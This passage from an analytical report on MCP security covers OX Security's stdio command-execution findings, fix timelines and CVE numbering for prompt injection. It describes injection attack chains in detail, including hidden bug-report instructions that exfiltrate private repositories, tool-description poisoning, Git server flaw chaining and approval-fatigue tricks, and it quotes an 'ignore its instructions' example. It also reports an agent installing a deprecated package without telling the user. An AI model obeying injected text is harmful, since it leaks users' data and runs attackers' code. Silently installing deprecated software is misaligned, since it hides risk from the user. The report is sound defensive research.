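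OX found four ways for an attacker to supply one:

1. The application has a settings page where people can enter a command, and the attacker can reach it.
2. The application allows only certain programs, but the attacker hides a command in the arguments. Flowise allowed npx, a tool that runs JavaScript packages, and npx has an option that runs any command.
3. Hostile text leads a coding assistant to change its own MCP settings.
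4. The settings page offers only HTTP connections, but the application still accepts a stdio command if the attacker edits the request.

OX Security's pages give different counts of CVE records. *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports ten, but its table has only nine different numbers because CVE-2026-33224 appears for both Bisheng and Jaaz. The more complete *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* gives Jaaz its own number and lists 17 products, 12 of which have CVE numbers.

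The advisory also names 13 projects whose maintainers rejected OX's report. They include MCP itself, the libraries FastMCP and LangChain's MCP adapters, and the coding assistants Cursor and Claude Code. Of 30 products in which OX reported the behaviour, 12 (40%) had a CVE number. Among coding assistants, only Windsurf got one. The others require at least one user approval before they change the settings, and their makers don't consider an approved change a vulnerability.

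The count has probably grown since. LangFlow, a tool for building AI agents, was one of the five products still without a CVE number. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) reports that LangFlow's owner, IBM, published two critical CVEs for it in October 2026. One covers an automatic login that OX used in its attack and that earlier fixes had only partly closed.

OX lists five earlier CVE records from other researchers as having the same core issue, including those for LibreChat, WeKnora and Cursor. These bring the total for this behaviour to 17 records. Only one of the 17, for MCP Inspector, concerns official code.

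OX's figures for the scale of the problem are less solid. The "150M+ downloads" seem to be the sum of three figures that flyingpenguin quotes: 73 million for the Python SDK, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP. FastMCP uses the SDK, so the sum would count many of its installations twice. OX found about 7,000 servers on the public internet and extrapolated to 200,000, according to *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*.

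The count of fixes has a similar problem. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* reports that the research led to patches for more than ten serious vulnerabilities, but OX's own table of ten products marks only three as patched. Six are marked "reported", and one has a warning.

### Whose flaw is it?

OX argues that the fault is in the SDKs. Many teams made the same mistake independently, and nothing in the SDK warned them. A change there would also reach every product that depends on it, while fixing products one at a time leaves the next developer free to repeat the mistake. OX proposed several changes to Anthropic:

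- Let developers define the permitted commands in advance, so that users can only choose from a list.
- Block high-risk programs by default.
- Require developers to set a flag, with a name such as "allow_unsafe_command_execution", before the SDK will run a command that comes from outside the code.

Anthropic declined. In the reply that flyingpenguin quotes, it described the behaviour as an explicit part of how stdio servers work and wrote that "this design does represent a secure default". According to OX, Anthropic also said that developers are responsible for checking the input. It later changed its security guidance to recommend caution with stdio. The maintainers of FastMCP and LangChain took much the same position as Anthropic.

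Model Context Protocol's policy explains this reasoning more fully. A stdio client and its server usually run with the same privileges on the same machine. A malicious server can already run code because the user started it, so the SDK doesn't try to protect either side from the other. *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* also describes a practical objection, that filtering commands in the SDK would either break stdio or move the problem elsewhere.

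Anthropic has the better case that this is not a vulnerability in the SDK. The function is meant to start a program, and it can't distinguish a developer's command from a stranger's, though the application can. SecurityWeek notes that GitHub's own installation withstood OX's tests, so it is possible to build such an application safely.

Flowise is OX's best example of how hard it is to filter commands effectively, since its developers filtered them and OX got around the filter in one step. But the example also counts against OX's proposal for a list of blocked or permitted programs in the SDK. Such a list could have the same gap, because ordinary MCP servers start with tools such as Python and npx, which can run almost anything. A list of complete commands, including arguments, would close the gap, but it would also prevent users from adding their own servers.

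The flag is OX's most convincing idea. An application whose developers set it would still be open to attack, but they would first have to write "unsafe" next to the user's input. At least a dozen teams passed such input to the SDK without adequate checks, so a warning at that point would probably have prevented some of these flaws. Anthropic could add the flag without accepting that the current behaviour is a vulnerability.

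The dispute affects the tallies. If the MCP project had accepted the behaviour as a flaw in its code, the rule on shared code would have led to at most ten records, one for each SDK, all of them official. Instead, OX's advisory has 12 records, none of them official.

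## How long fixes take

Shi and colleagues found that maintainers of MCP servers took an average of 37 days to fix a flaw after it became public. That average covers only fixed flaws, and accounting for unfixed ones raises it to about 64 days. Waits look longer still when measured from the researcher's private report. In the cases with published timelines, the official project took between 79 and 183 days from that report, and it declined to fix some flaws.

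### Four intervals

People use "fixing time" for several different intervals:

- Private report to fix. This is how long maintainers take once they know about a flaw. Outsiders can measure it only when the researcher publishes a timeline, as Beber did.
- Public report to fix. During this time attackers can read about a flaw that users can't yet patch. Shi and colleagues measured this interval.
- Fix to publication. The repaired code is often visible on GitHub, but few users know that they need it. Tran, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Pocevolve*, measured this interval for CVE records in general.
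- Fix to installation. Users remain exposed until they install the fixed version. There is no good measurement of this for MCP, although download counts give some idea of how many people still install unfixed software.

### Why 37 days is too short

Shi and colleagues collected the public issues, advisories and fixing commits for each of the 53 flaws they studied. Maintainers had fixed 41 of the flaws (77%), taking a mean of 37.3 days from the first public report to the fixing commit. The other 12 had been public for a mean of 92.3 days when data collection ended.

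The researchers also sorted the maintainers' responses into four categories, which they took from earlier work on AI agents:

| Response | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-priority mitigation | 33 | 62% |
| Low-priority mitigation | 8 | 15% |
| Responded, but did not mitigate | 9 | 17% |
| No response | 3 | 6% |

Shi et al. call the response "generally slow and inadequate". That seems harsh, since maintainers responded in some way to 50 of the 53 reports. It's also hard to say whether 37 days is slow without the same figure for similar small projects that don't use MCP.

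But the 37.3-day average understates how long fixes take, because it includes only flaws that have been fixed. Suppose two flaws become public on the same day, and maintainers fix one after 10 days and the other after 300. A researcher who stops collecting data on day 100 will report an average of 10 days. The 12 unfixed flaws in this study had already gone unfixed for more than twice the 37.3-day average.

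A standard correction is to count the waiting time of the unfixed flaws as well. It assumes a constant fixing rate, meaning that every open flaw has the same chance of being fixed on any given day. The best estimate of that rate is the number of fixes divided by the total days that all the flaws spent open:

```
days open, fixed flaws     = 41 × 37.3       = 1,529
days open, unfixed flaws   = 12 × 92.3       = 1,108
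total days open                              = 2,637

fixing rate                = 41 ÷ 2,637      = 1.6% per day
mean time to fix           = 2,637 ÷ 41      = about 64 days
median time to fix         = 64.3 × ln 2     = about 45 days
```

On this estimate, about a quarter of flaws would still be open 90 days after they became public. The sample is small, so even if the assumption were exactly right, the true mean could plausibly be from 47 to 87 days.

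The assumption is not exactly right, because it gives a flaw in an abandoned hobby project the same chance of being fixed tomorrow as a flaw in a company's main product. At the other extreme, if nobody ever fixes the 12 open flaws and the constant rate applies only to the other 41, the mean is infinite, but half of all flaws are still fixed within about 39 days. The median barely changes between these assumptions, while the mean depends almost entirely on what happens to those 12 flaws, so the median of roughly 40 to 45 days is the better figure to quote.

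A constant rate may also hide a cluster of very fast fixes. The filesystem server's flaws, for example, took zero days by this measure. Shi and colleagues don't explain how they counted such cases, or cases where the fix came first. Only 18 of their 53 flaws came from GitHub issues, so at least 23 of the fixed ones came from NVD records. If all 23 counted as zero days, the 18 flaws from issues would have averaged 85 days. That is an extreme case, since some flaws with CVE numbers were public in an issue first. Still, the 37-day average could easily combine many same-day fixes with some very slow ones.

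### The size and quality of fixes

The average fix in the study changed 203.6 lines of code across 5.5 functions and 3.3 files. Shi and colleagues conclude that maintainers can't usually repair these flaws with a one-line patch. They report only means, though, so a few very large commits could account for much of the total. Maintainers also sometimes include unrelated changes in the same commit.

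Some fixes change only a few lines of code. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) describes one for the official server for PostgreSQL databases. The server was supposed to let a model read data but not change it, so it ran each query inside a read-only transaction. An attacker could end the transaction by starting the query with "COMMIT;" and then add a command to delete every table. Datadog's patch makes the database accept only one statement at a time and closes the connection after each call.

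Shi and colleagues sorted the 41 fixes by strategy:

- 19 used what they call secure implementation, which presumably means replacing an unsafe operation with a safer one, as Datadog did.
- 17 sanitized the input, like Markdownify's address filter.
- 3 removed the feature.
- 2 isolated the server from the rest of the system.

Four of the 41 fixes (10%) left the flaw exploitable, so 37 of the 53 flaws (70%) had a fix that worked. Counting those four as unfixed raises the mean time to fix, assuming a constant fix rate, from 64 days to at least 71, since this leaves out the days they stayed open after the failed fix.

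A test that replays the attack could catch some failed fixes, but maintainers often don't write one. Tran and colleagues examined CVE patches for all kinds of software and found no test files in 70% of them.

### Fixed before publication

Tran and colleagues took a snapshot of all 359,627 CVE records in June 2026 and retrieved GitHub patches for 26,803 of them. For 97.1% of these, the earliest patch came before the CVE record. The median gap was 18 days and the mean was 147.

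These results don't necessarily contradict Shi and colleagues' finding that flaws stay open for weeks after they become public, because the two studies use different dates for when a flaw becomes public. Shi and colleagues use the date of the first public report, which can be a GitHub issue without a CVE number. Tran and colleagues use the date the CVE record was published.

Suppose a user describes a flaw in a public issue on 1 March, the maintainer fixes it on 7 April, and the CVE record comes out on 25 April. Counting from the issue, the flaw was public for 37 days without a fix. Counting from the CVE record, the maintainer fixed it 18 days before disclosure. Both are correct, but the first is more useful to someone who was running the software in March.

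The 97.1% also doesn't measure how many flaws get fixed. Tran and colleagues could only include CVE records that linked to a patch, so the sample can't contain flaws that nobody has fixed. Just 9% of all CVE records link to a patch on GitHub.

The gap between fixing a flaw and publishing the advisory can be dangerous because attackers can study the patch. Tran and colleagues built PoCEvolve, a system that uses a language model to write a working exploit from the patch and the project's code. Its best version succeeded on 85% of 190 JavaScript flaws, at an average cost of no more than 25 cents per flaw. A maintainer who commits a fix openly and publishes the advisory weeks later may help attackers before users hear about the problem. Maintainers can avoid this by keeping the fix private until the advisory is ready.

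### Timelines from private reports

Researchers have published enough dates to reconstruct the timelines of several MCP cases. The rows in this table concern official code, except for Zed's copy of the Postgres server, which is vendor code, and mcp-remote, which is community code.

| Flaw | Private report | Fix | Publication | Report to fix | Fix to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git server, repositories in any folder | 24 June 2025 | 25 September 2025 | 17 December 2025 | 93 days | 83 days |
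| Git server, path traversal | 24 June 2025 | 17 December 2025 | 17 December 2025 | 176 days | 0 days |
| Git server, argument injection | 6 July 2025 | 17 December 2025 | 17 December 2025 | 164 days | 0 days |
| MCP Inspector, missing authentication | 26 March 2025 | 13 June 2025 | 13 June 2025 | 79 days | 0 days |
| Postgres server, SQL injection | 27 November 2024 | 29 May 2025, never released | 21 August 2025 | 183 days | 84 days |
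| The same flaw in Zed's copy | 9 April 2025 | 9 April 2025 | 21 August 2025 | 0 days | 134 days |
| mcp-remote, command injection | Not published | 17 June 2025 | 9 July 2025 | Unknown | 22 days |
| SQLite server, SQL injection | 11 June 2025 | None | After the report | No fix | No fix |

These cases aren't a representative sample. Researchers probably publish timelines more often for serious flaws, or when the wait annoyed them.

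Much of the delay in fixing the Git server came before Anthropic agreed that there was a problem. According to *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, by the security company Cyata, its first report was marked "informative" within a day, and Anthropic took no action on it. Cyata kept looking and in July sent a second report showing how an attacker could overwrite files and run code. Anthropic reopened the case on 24 July and accepted the report on 10 September.

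Cyata dates the fix to 17 December, but GitLab lists version 2025.9.25 as safe from the flaw that let the server create repositories in any folder. The version numbers are dates, so the project probably fixed this flaw in late September, by removing the tool. The version's date is 15 days after Anthropic accepted the report and 93 days after Cyata sent it. The other two fixes came 98 days after acceptance.

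The CVE record for the argument injection flaw came out shortly before the fix. The INCIBE entry, dated 17 December, tells users to update to the fixed version "when it is released". Cyata recommends version 2025.12.18 or later, so users probably had to wait about a day.

**MCP Inspector.** *Anthropic MCP Inspector Remote Code Execution*, by the security company Tenable, includes a detailed log. Tenable first asked for a contact on 6 March 2025 and sent the details on 26 March, after almost three weeks of discussing with Anthropic whose disclosure policy would apply. Anthropic confirmed the fix on 13 June, and GCVE's *GHSA-7f8r-222p-6f5g* (2025) shows that the advisory came out the same day.

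One can give at least four answers for how long this fix took:

- 99 days from Tenable's first message.
- 79 days from the details.
- 56 days from an independent report by Oligo Security on 18 April, which Lumelsky (2025), in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector*, describes.
- At least 7 days from the first public information, since Tenable told Anthropic on 6 June that there was already a public resource about the flaw.

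A study that uses Shi and colleagues' definition would record the last of these.

An unnamed researcher reported the flaw in the Postgres server eight days after the server's first release. Datadog Security Labs found it independently and sent Anthropic a report and a patch on 1 April 2025. Anthropic fixed the code 58 days later. Zed Industries, which maintains its own copy of the server, received the same patch on 9 April and released a fixed version that day.

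Anthropic archived the server on the day it fixed the code, and didn't release the fixed version on npm, the site from which most developers install JavaScript packages. Shi and colleagues measure fix time up to the commit that fixes the code, so they count this flaw as fixed. People were still downloading the vulnerable package 21,000 times a week in August 2025.

**mcp-remote.** JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) thanks the maintainer for "promptly fixing" the flaw but doesn't say when JFrog reported it. The fixed version came out on 17 June 2025, according to a news story republished by RedGem as *Critical mcp-remote Vulnerability Enables Remote Code Execution, Impacting 437,000+ Downloads*. JFrog published the details 22 days later, so users who update regularly had some time to get the fix. "Promptly" doesn't help much in estimating the report date, because Lumelsky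 also uses it for the 56-day wait at MCP Inspector.

The flaw in the SQLite server was never fixed in the official code. Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* reports that the company told Anthropic about the flaw 13 days after the project had archived the server. Anthropic replied that the code was an archived demonstration and therefore "out of scope". By then, people had copied the repository more than 5,000 times. Each copy now needs its own repair, and Trend Micro has published instructions for making it.

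Anthropic's position is reasonable for code it labelled as a demonstration unsuitable for production, but people used these servers anyway.

### Deprecated servers that agents still install

Archived servers still gain new users, partly because AI coding agents install them. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, describes a study by Glow Labs, a security research group, of real coding sessions. When a developer asked for "a GitHub MCP", for example, the agent chose the archived reference server instead of the one GitHub maintains.

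Glow Labs looked only at sessions in which an agent installed or suggested a deprecated server. In 98% of them, the agent seems to have used a package name the model had learned in training, and in the remaining 2% the user had explicitly requested the old package. The study doesn't show how often agents install or suggest deprecated servers, but the problem seems widespread, since it appeared in several coding tools and with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

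Glow Labs found four high-severity flaws in the archived servers. The worst is in the server for Puppeteer, a tool that controls a web browser. An attacker can use prompt injection to make the server start any program on the machine instead of the browser. The maintainers closed the report as out of scope, as they had with the SQLite flaw. Glow Labs had seen no attacks by November 2026.

People and automated systems have downloaded these deprecated packages more than 17.3 million times since July 2025, or roughly 250,000 times a week. The number of users is probably much smaller, because one machine can download a package many times.

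Normal security tools are unlikely to warn the people affected. Many companies use scanners that compare a project's list of packages with a database of known flaws. A server that an agent starts through npx isn't on the list, and the four flaws have no CVE numbers. Agents may not warn users either. In one session, an agent looked up the package, received the message "This package is deprecated", and installed it without telling the user.

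Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, told Zorz that three groups could solve the problem. The makers of coding tools could block deprecated servers, but all of them would have to do it. AI companies could update their models' information about MCP packages, but Cohen thinks this is too expensive to be likely. The package owners could fix the flaws, which would protect people who keep using the servers.

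A fix from the owners looks like the best option. It would take one release per package, and the repaired code for the Postgres server already existed in May 2025. The maintainers have said only that they would consider marking the Puppeteer package as deprecated on npm. Developers would then see a warning, but npx would still install the package.

Fixes for maintained software can also be slow to reach users. In September 2026, the developers of the web framework Laravel fixed flaws in its AI and MCP packages. Barnes (2026) warned in *Laravel AI SDK and Laravel MCP Security Fixes* that scanners might miss the flaws because neither advisory had a CVE number yet.

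Packages that depend on an SDK can also delay its fixes. The project disclosed the data leak in the TypeScript SDK, CVE-2026-25536, on 4 February 2026, with a fix in version 1.26.0. Older releases of mcp-handler still accepted vulnerable versions of the SDK, and GitLab dates the advisory about this to 1 April, 56 days later.

### The TypeScript SDK advisories of October 2026

Sometimes installing the fixed version isn't enough. On 20 October 2026, the MCP project published five advisories for its TypeScript SDK, and for three of them, developers must also change their own code or settings. KIberblick lists the fixes by package. Version 1 of the SDK is a single package, while version 2 has separate packages for servers and clients.

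| Flaw | Severity | Fixed in | What developers must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-111770: one client receives another's response | High | 2.3.0 | Update and restructure the server |
| CVE-2026-111771: server accepts login tokens meant for another service | Medium | 1.32.0 and 2.3.0 | Update and turn on a check |
| CVE-2026-111768: one request can exhaust the server's memory | High | 1.32.0 and 2.3.0 | Update and set limits |
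| CVE-2026-111769: client forwards private data to other domains | Medium | 1.32.0 and 2.3.0 | Update |
| CVE-2026-111767: experimental tasks aren't tied to a session | High | 1.32.0 | Update |

The flaws affect software that communicates over HTTP. Servers that use only stdio are safe.

In the first flaw, the SDK could send one client's data to another if the developer's code shared one server object between them. The SDK matched responses to requests by number, and each client starts counting at 0, so two clients normally send requests with the same numbers. Developers who followed the official examples probably had this problem, because the instructions for four of the project's own packages showed a shared object.

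KIberblick writes that updating alone changes nothing for three of the flaws, but its description of this one suggests otherwise. After the update, the SDK blocks clients from sharing the object. That stops the leak, but developers will quickly notice that an affected server also stops working until they restructure the code to create a new object for each request or session.

The token and memory flaws are more likely to go unnoticed, because the new protections are off by default and the server continues to work as before. To turn on the token check, a developer has to tell the SDK which service the tokens should be for and change the code that reads them. If the developer does only the first step, the server rejects every request. To fix the memory flaw, the developer has to limit the number of items in a request. Without a limit, an attacker with no account can crash the server with a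 single request of less than 4 MiB.

The project probably left these protections off to avoid breaking existing servers, since it can't know which tokens or request sizes each one needs. But a scanner that checks only version numbers will report both flaws as fixed as soon as the developer updates, even if the server is still vulnerable.

Having two versions of the SDK also gives the project more to fix. The mixed-up responses closely resemble the leak described in OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026). The project fixed that leak in the older SDK in February, but the newer packages had a similar flaw until October. The Python SDK also has two version lines, and The Hacker News reports that its September flaw needed fixes in both, in versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0.

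## Prompt injection and the limits of CVE numbering

The CVE Program's rules don't exclude prompt injection, and 29 CVE records listed it as a weakness type by mid-November 2026. But the best-known prompt injection attacks on MCP users, including the 2025 demonstrations with GitHub's MCP server and a WhatsApp server, apparently never got CVE numbers. Getting a number depends partly on whether anyone requests one, and is much more likely if researchers can name a check that the software should have made.

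### What the rules count as a vulnerability

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability in two parts: a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, and a set of conditions that allows "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". The second part matters for AI applications. If an attacker can get an application to run a command without asking the user first, when it is supposed to ask, that violates its policy even if every line of code runs as written.

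CNAs have to use judgement, but the rules give them some direction on hard cases:

- They must not base the decision solely on the type of technology, such as AI or cloud software.
- They should assign a number whether or not a fix exists.
- They should treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, though they may make an exception for defaults that are well documented and widely known.
- They should not count well-documented or commonly understood changes that an authorized user makes to the defaults.
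- They should not count ways around an "inherently imperfect" defence, such as a filter that tries to detect attacks, unless the defence is fundamentally ineffective or its code has a specific flaw.
- If they still can't decide after a reasonable effort, they should assign a number.

The rules on settings could treat two MCP clients differently even if they behave identically. A client that runs every tool call without asking has an insecure default if it does so from installation, but probably not if it does so because the user clicked "Always Allow". *mcp-security-workshop* (2026), a catalogue of MCP attacks compiled that March, describes how a malicious server can exploit this distinction by sending approval requests until the user gets tired of them and clicks "Always Allow".

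### Who decides, and how to challenge a refusal

If a CNA refuses to number a flaw that is already public, a supervising organisation decides. If the flaw isn't public and the CNA says it isn't a vulnerability, the requester has to use the CVE program's dispute process. If the CNA accepts that the flaw is a vulnerability but won't number it, the requester can ask a CNA of last resort, which handles cases that no other CNA covers.

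MITRE, the non-profit organisation that runs much of the CVE Program, is one of these CNAs of last resort. It accepts requests directly from people who find flaws if the supplier won't request a CVE number or can't be reached.

A maintainer can't prevent a CVE record just by calling the behaviour intended. According to a comment recorded in the CVE Program's *CVE CNA Workshop Meeting Notes 2024* (2024), the most a company can do is decline to write the record and then dispute the one someone else writes. The rules also favour assignment, because they say other CNAs should agree when a supplier says that a vulnerability exists, but don't tell them to agree when a supplier says that there is none.

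Anyone can dispute a decision or a published record. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy*, the person first sends the CNA their reasons and evidence. The CNA has three business days to acknowledge the dispute and, after reviewing it, five to decide. These deadlines probably come from the policy's first version, which a second version replaced in July 2025, according to VulDB's *CNA Rules*. If the two sides never agree, the record can stay public with a "disputed" tag and an explanation.

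The program's leaders aren't sure this works well. At an October 2025 meeting, some members of the CVE Board (2025) suggested that a group with several perspectives should make the final decision. Others preferred to keep both sides' views in the record and let users judge.

Because there are so many ways to get a CVE number, the lack of one doesn't prove that a CNA refused to assign it. The researcher may never have asked. Security companies that demonstrate a new attack may care more about publishing it than about requesting a number, especially if the attack works against many products.

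### Guidance on AI flaws

The CVE program has been working on guidance for AI since at least August 2024, when it formed an AI working group, according to the security company Zafran. In January 2025 the group was drafting a statement on when AI-related flaws should get CVE numbers, according to minutes of the CVE Board (2025). By October it had a draft "playbook" that covered prompt injection. The group told the Board that most problems arise in applications that use AI models, not in the models themselves. The Board discussed whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, but no final version seems to be public as of December 2026.

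The program's more recent work on AI has mostly concerned a different problem, the large number of flaws that AI systems find in ordinary software. More than 700 people registered for a forum on this in July 2026, according to the CVE Program (2026). The program has also designed a six-month pilot in which frontier AI companies can become CNAs for flaws they discover. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* bars them from numbering a flaw if the product's supplier is a CNA, and it doesn't specify how to treat prompt injection.

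### CWE-1427

Prompt injection has had its own entry, *CWE-1427*, in MITRE's list of weakness types since November 2024. The entry describes a product that builds prompts from outside data in a way that prevents the model from distinguishing the user's input from the developer's instructions. Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted the entry, and MITRE classifies it as a kind of command injection.

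MITRE's simplest example is a chatbot that takes two CWE numbers from the user, inserts them into a prompt, and explains the difference between the two weaknesses. An attacker can follow the second number with a sentence telling the model to ignore its instructions and write a poem about parrots. The fix is to accept only "CWE-" followed by digits.

That fix works because valid input has a known format that the program can check. An MCP client that fetches web pages, emails or bug reports has no such format to check against. MITRE acknowledges that a model often has no way to identify malicious instructions, but it also rates "proper sanitization" of input as highly effective. That rating seems far too high for free text.

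According to a note in the CWE-1427 entry, another CWE number may be more suitable for indirect prompt injection, in which the hostile text comes from a third-party source that the application shouldn't have trusted. Most of the well-known MCP attacks are of this type. CNAs can reasonably disagree about how to classify them, so a search for CWE-1427 will miss some.

CIRCL's *CWE-1427* listed 29 records of this type in mid-November 2026, for AI software of all kinds. A similar GCVE listing had 19 in August, so the count rose by about half in three months. It is still small compared with the 8,311 CVE records of all types published in the preceding 180 days by VulnCheck, the company that numbered the most recent of the 29.

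That most recent record shows that an injection can qualify for a CVE number without causing much harm. It covers OpsTree REMS, a monitoring product in which a logged-in user could get the chat assistant to reveal its hidden instructions. VulnCheck reserved the number 52 days after the flaw became public, published the record within ten minutes, and rated the flaw medium severity. In the GitHub demonstration, an attacker could obtain private code and salary information, but it seems to have no CVE record.

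### Injected text that reaches an ordinary code flaw

Cases in which injected text triggers a conventional programming mistake are the easiest to number. The three flaws in the official Git server are a good example, because an attacker could combine them using only text in a README file or a bug report. *mcp-security-workshop* describes the steps:

1. The model reads the text and, following its instructions, uses the Git server to create a repository in a folder that should be off-limits.
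2. It uses a separate filesystem server to write a settings file for that repository. The file tells Git to run a command of the attacker's choice when it processes certain files.
3. The next Git operation runs the command.

The Git server's three flaws have CVE numbers. The injection itself doesn't need one, because the maintainers could fix the code without making any model more resistant to hostile text. But the records classify the mistakes in the code, so a tally by weakness type will count the flaws as path traversal or argument injection. Such tallies understate how often prompt injection plays a part in an attack.

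### A client that acts without asking

In some applications, injected text can trigger an action that should have required the user's approval. The rules also favour assigning a CVE number in these cases, because the approval step is a security policy that developers can enforce in code.

CurXecute (CVE-2025-54135), a flaw in the code editor Cursor, is the best-known MCP case. Cursor asked for approval before editing an existing MCP settings file, but not before creating a new one. Hostile text could lead the model to create a settings file containing a command, which Cursor would then run. Zealynx, an audit firm that keeps an index of MCP incidents, lists the flaw's severity as 9.8.

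Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a set of tools for AI agents, had two similar flaws in August 2026. In CVE-2026-18733, listed by GCVE, a prompt injection could bypass the approval step for shell commands. CVE-2026-78379 affected a tool that runs Python code. According to GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a crafted prompt could call that tool through another tool and pass a setting that turned off the approval request. Both flaws have fixed versions, so scanners can use these records.

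Loading instructions from an untrusted folder is a closely related mistake. Eclipse Theia, a platform for building code editors, automatically loaded prompt files from any project the user opened, and these files could replace the AI agent's own instructions. GCVE lists this as CVE-2026-46580, fixed in version 1.71.0. The coding agent DeepSeek-Reasonix seems to have had a similar problem. Its record lists two weakness types, CWE-1427 and CWE-349. CWE-349 covers software that accepts untrusted data along with trusted data, and it may well fit many MCP attacks better than CWE-1427.

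The rule about imperfect defences sets the limit of this group. If an application uses a second model to detect hostile text, a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) should normally not assign a CVE number just because an attacker finds wording that the model misses. The CNA should assign one if an attacker can switch off an application's approval step.

### A hosted service that its operator fixes

When a flaw is only in a company's own servers, the company can fix it for all customers at once, without them installing anything. The CVE Program still allows such a flaw to be given a CVE number. CNAs can add the tag "exclusively-hosted-service" to records for products that exist only as hosted services.

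EchoLeak is the standard example of prompt injection. Researchers at Aim Labs found that an attacker's email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data from the recipient's files. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and published it as CVE-2025-32711 in June 2025.

Other operators don't have to follow Microsoft's example. Under the rules, a CNA should disclose and number a flaw if it could cause significant harm, or if people outside the company need to act or assess their risk. But this is only a recommendation, and the CNA must not assign a number if nobody intends to make the flaw public. A company that finds an injection flaw in its own service and fixes it quietly may therefore leave no record.

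This gap isn't specific to AI. Zealynx lists two other hosted cases without CVE numbers, and neither involved prompt injection. In June 2025, some users of Asana's MCP server could access other customers' data. In October, the MCP server registry Smithery had a path traversal flaw in the system that built its servers.

### Behaviour that the maintainer calls intended

In the hardest cases, no single program seems to be flawed. In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated one such case with GitHub's MCP server. The attacker posts a bug report containing hidden instructions to a user's public repository. The user asks an agent to look at the open reports. The agent reads the instructions, collects information from the user's private repositories, and publishes it in a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public one. The attack worked with Claude 4 Opus, despite its safety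 training.

Each part arguably worked as intended. The server gave the model data that the user's login allowed it to read, and the model chose which tools to use. As *MCP Security Through the Lens of CVE Data and Breach Analysis* says of this and several other incidents, "the systems operated as designed". Users can reduce the risk by giving the agent a login limited to one repository, but patching the server alone wouldn't remove it.

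A similar flaw in GitLab did get a number, CVE-2024-3303. An attacker could use prompt injection to obtain the contents of a private issue, according to GCVE's *CWE-1427*. The harm was of the same kind and probably smaller. But GitLab treated the flaw as its own and fixed it in three release lines, while nobody released a version of GitHub's server that stops the attack.

It is even less clear who is responsible for the vulnerability in Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration from April 2025. The user connects a malicious MCP server alongside a legitimate WhatsApp server. The malicious server's tool description contains instructions to copy the user's chat history into outgoing messages, and the model follows them even if it never calls the malicious tool.

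The malicious server can't be the product with the flaw, since CVE rules forbid assigning numbers to general-purpose code that is intentionally malicious. The WhatsApp server only sent the messages it was told to send. The remaining candidates are the client, which puts every server's descriptions into one context, and the protocol, which doesn't require clients to keep them apart.

The CVE rules cover products that are vulnerable because of how they use another product's functionality or specification. If there is a secure way to use it, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own CVE number; otherwise, the problem gets a single number. CNAs that can't tell whether a secure way exists should number each product separately. The numbering that followed OX Security's disclosure fits these rules, since individual applications got numbers and the SDKs didn't.

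Clients could partly defend against the WhatsApp attack by running untrusted servers in separate sessions, though this makes it harder to combine tools. Under the rules, the attack should therefore get either one record for the protocol or one for each client that mixes servers without isolation. It should get none only if the CNA decides that there is no vulnerability.

CVE rules allow CNAs to recognize new vulnerabilities when technology or attitudes change, as happened with protocols that send data unencrypted. If a consensus forms that clients must isolate servers, behaviour now considered intended could later get CVE numbers.

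### The cases compared

| Case | Kind | CVE number |
|---|---|---|
| Git server, three combined flaws | Ordinary code flaws | CVE-2025-68143, -68144 and -68145 |
| CurXecute in Cursor | Client doesn't ask | CVE-2025-54135 |
| Amazon's Strands tools | Client doesn't ask | CVE-2026-18733 and CVE-2026-78379 |
| EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Hosted service | CVE-2025-32711 |
| GitHub's MCP server, 2025 | No obvious flaw in the server | None found |
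| WhatsApp tool poisoning, 2025 | No obvious flaw in either server's code | None found |
| "Comment and Control", 2026 | Called outside the design by one vendor | None reported |

Both *mcp-security-workshop* and Zealynx list the GitHub and WhatsApp cases without a CVE number. The compilers are unlikely to have missed one, since these are among the most widely discussed MCP attacks.

Three of Cursor's flaws with CVE numbers involve an identifiable missing or broken check: CurXecute, CVE-2025-54136 and CVE-2025-59944. In CVE-2025-54136, Cursor didn't recheck a configuration that the user had approved. In CVE-2025-59944, an attacker could get around the protection on the settings file by changing the capitalization of its name.

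*mcp-security-workshop* lists two other attacks on Cursor without CVE numbers. One used hidden text in a Google Doc, and the other used a ticket in the project-tracking tool Jira. Both could expose a developer's credentials, and the first could also run code. The catalogue attributes them to agents mixing outside text with powerful tools, and names no failed check. It does, however, name a missing integrity check for another unnumbered flaw, in which a malicious server could run scripts in Cursor's built-in browser.

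The most surprising omission from the CVE catalogue may be a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In April 2025 the security company Trail of Bits showed that a server could hide instructions in a tool description by using special characters that change the colours in a terminal. The user couldn't see the instructions, but the model could read them. The researchers identified an affected version, 0.2.76, and the client only has to strip out the characters to fix the flaw. The CVE rules would seem to support giving it a number.

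### What vendors accept

Companies often accept a prompt injection report as worth fixing or paying for, but don't publish the issue as a vulnerability. "Comment and Control", a 2026 attack on coding agents, is an example. It uses the same kind of hostile text as attacks on MCP, though it doesn't target MCP itself.

SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that security engineer Aonan Guan discovered a prompt injection attack with help from researchers at Johns Hopkins University. It worked against Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent, which all run automatically on code repositories. Attackers could put instructions in a pull request title, a bug report or a comment and get the agent to reveal secrets such as API keys.

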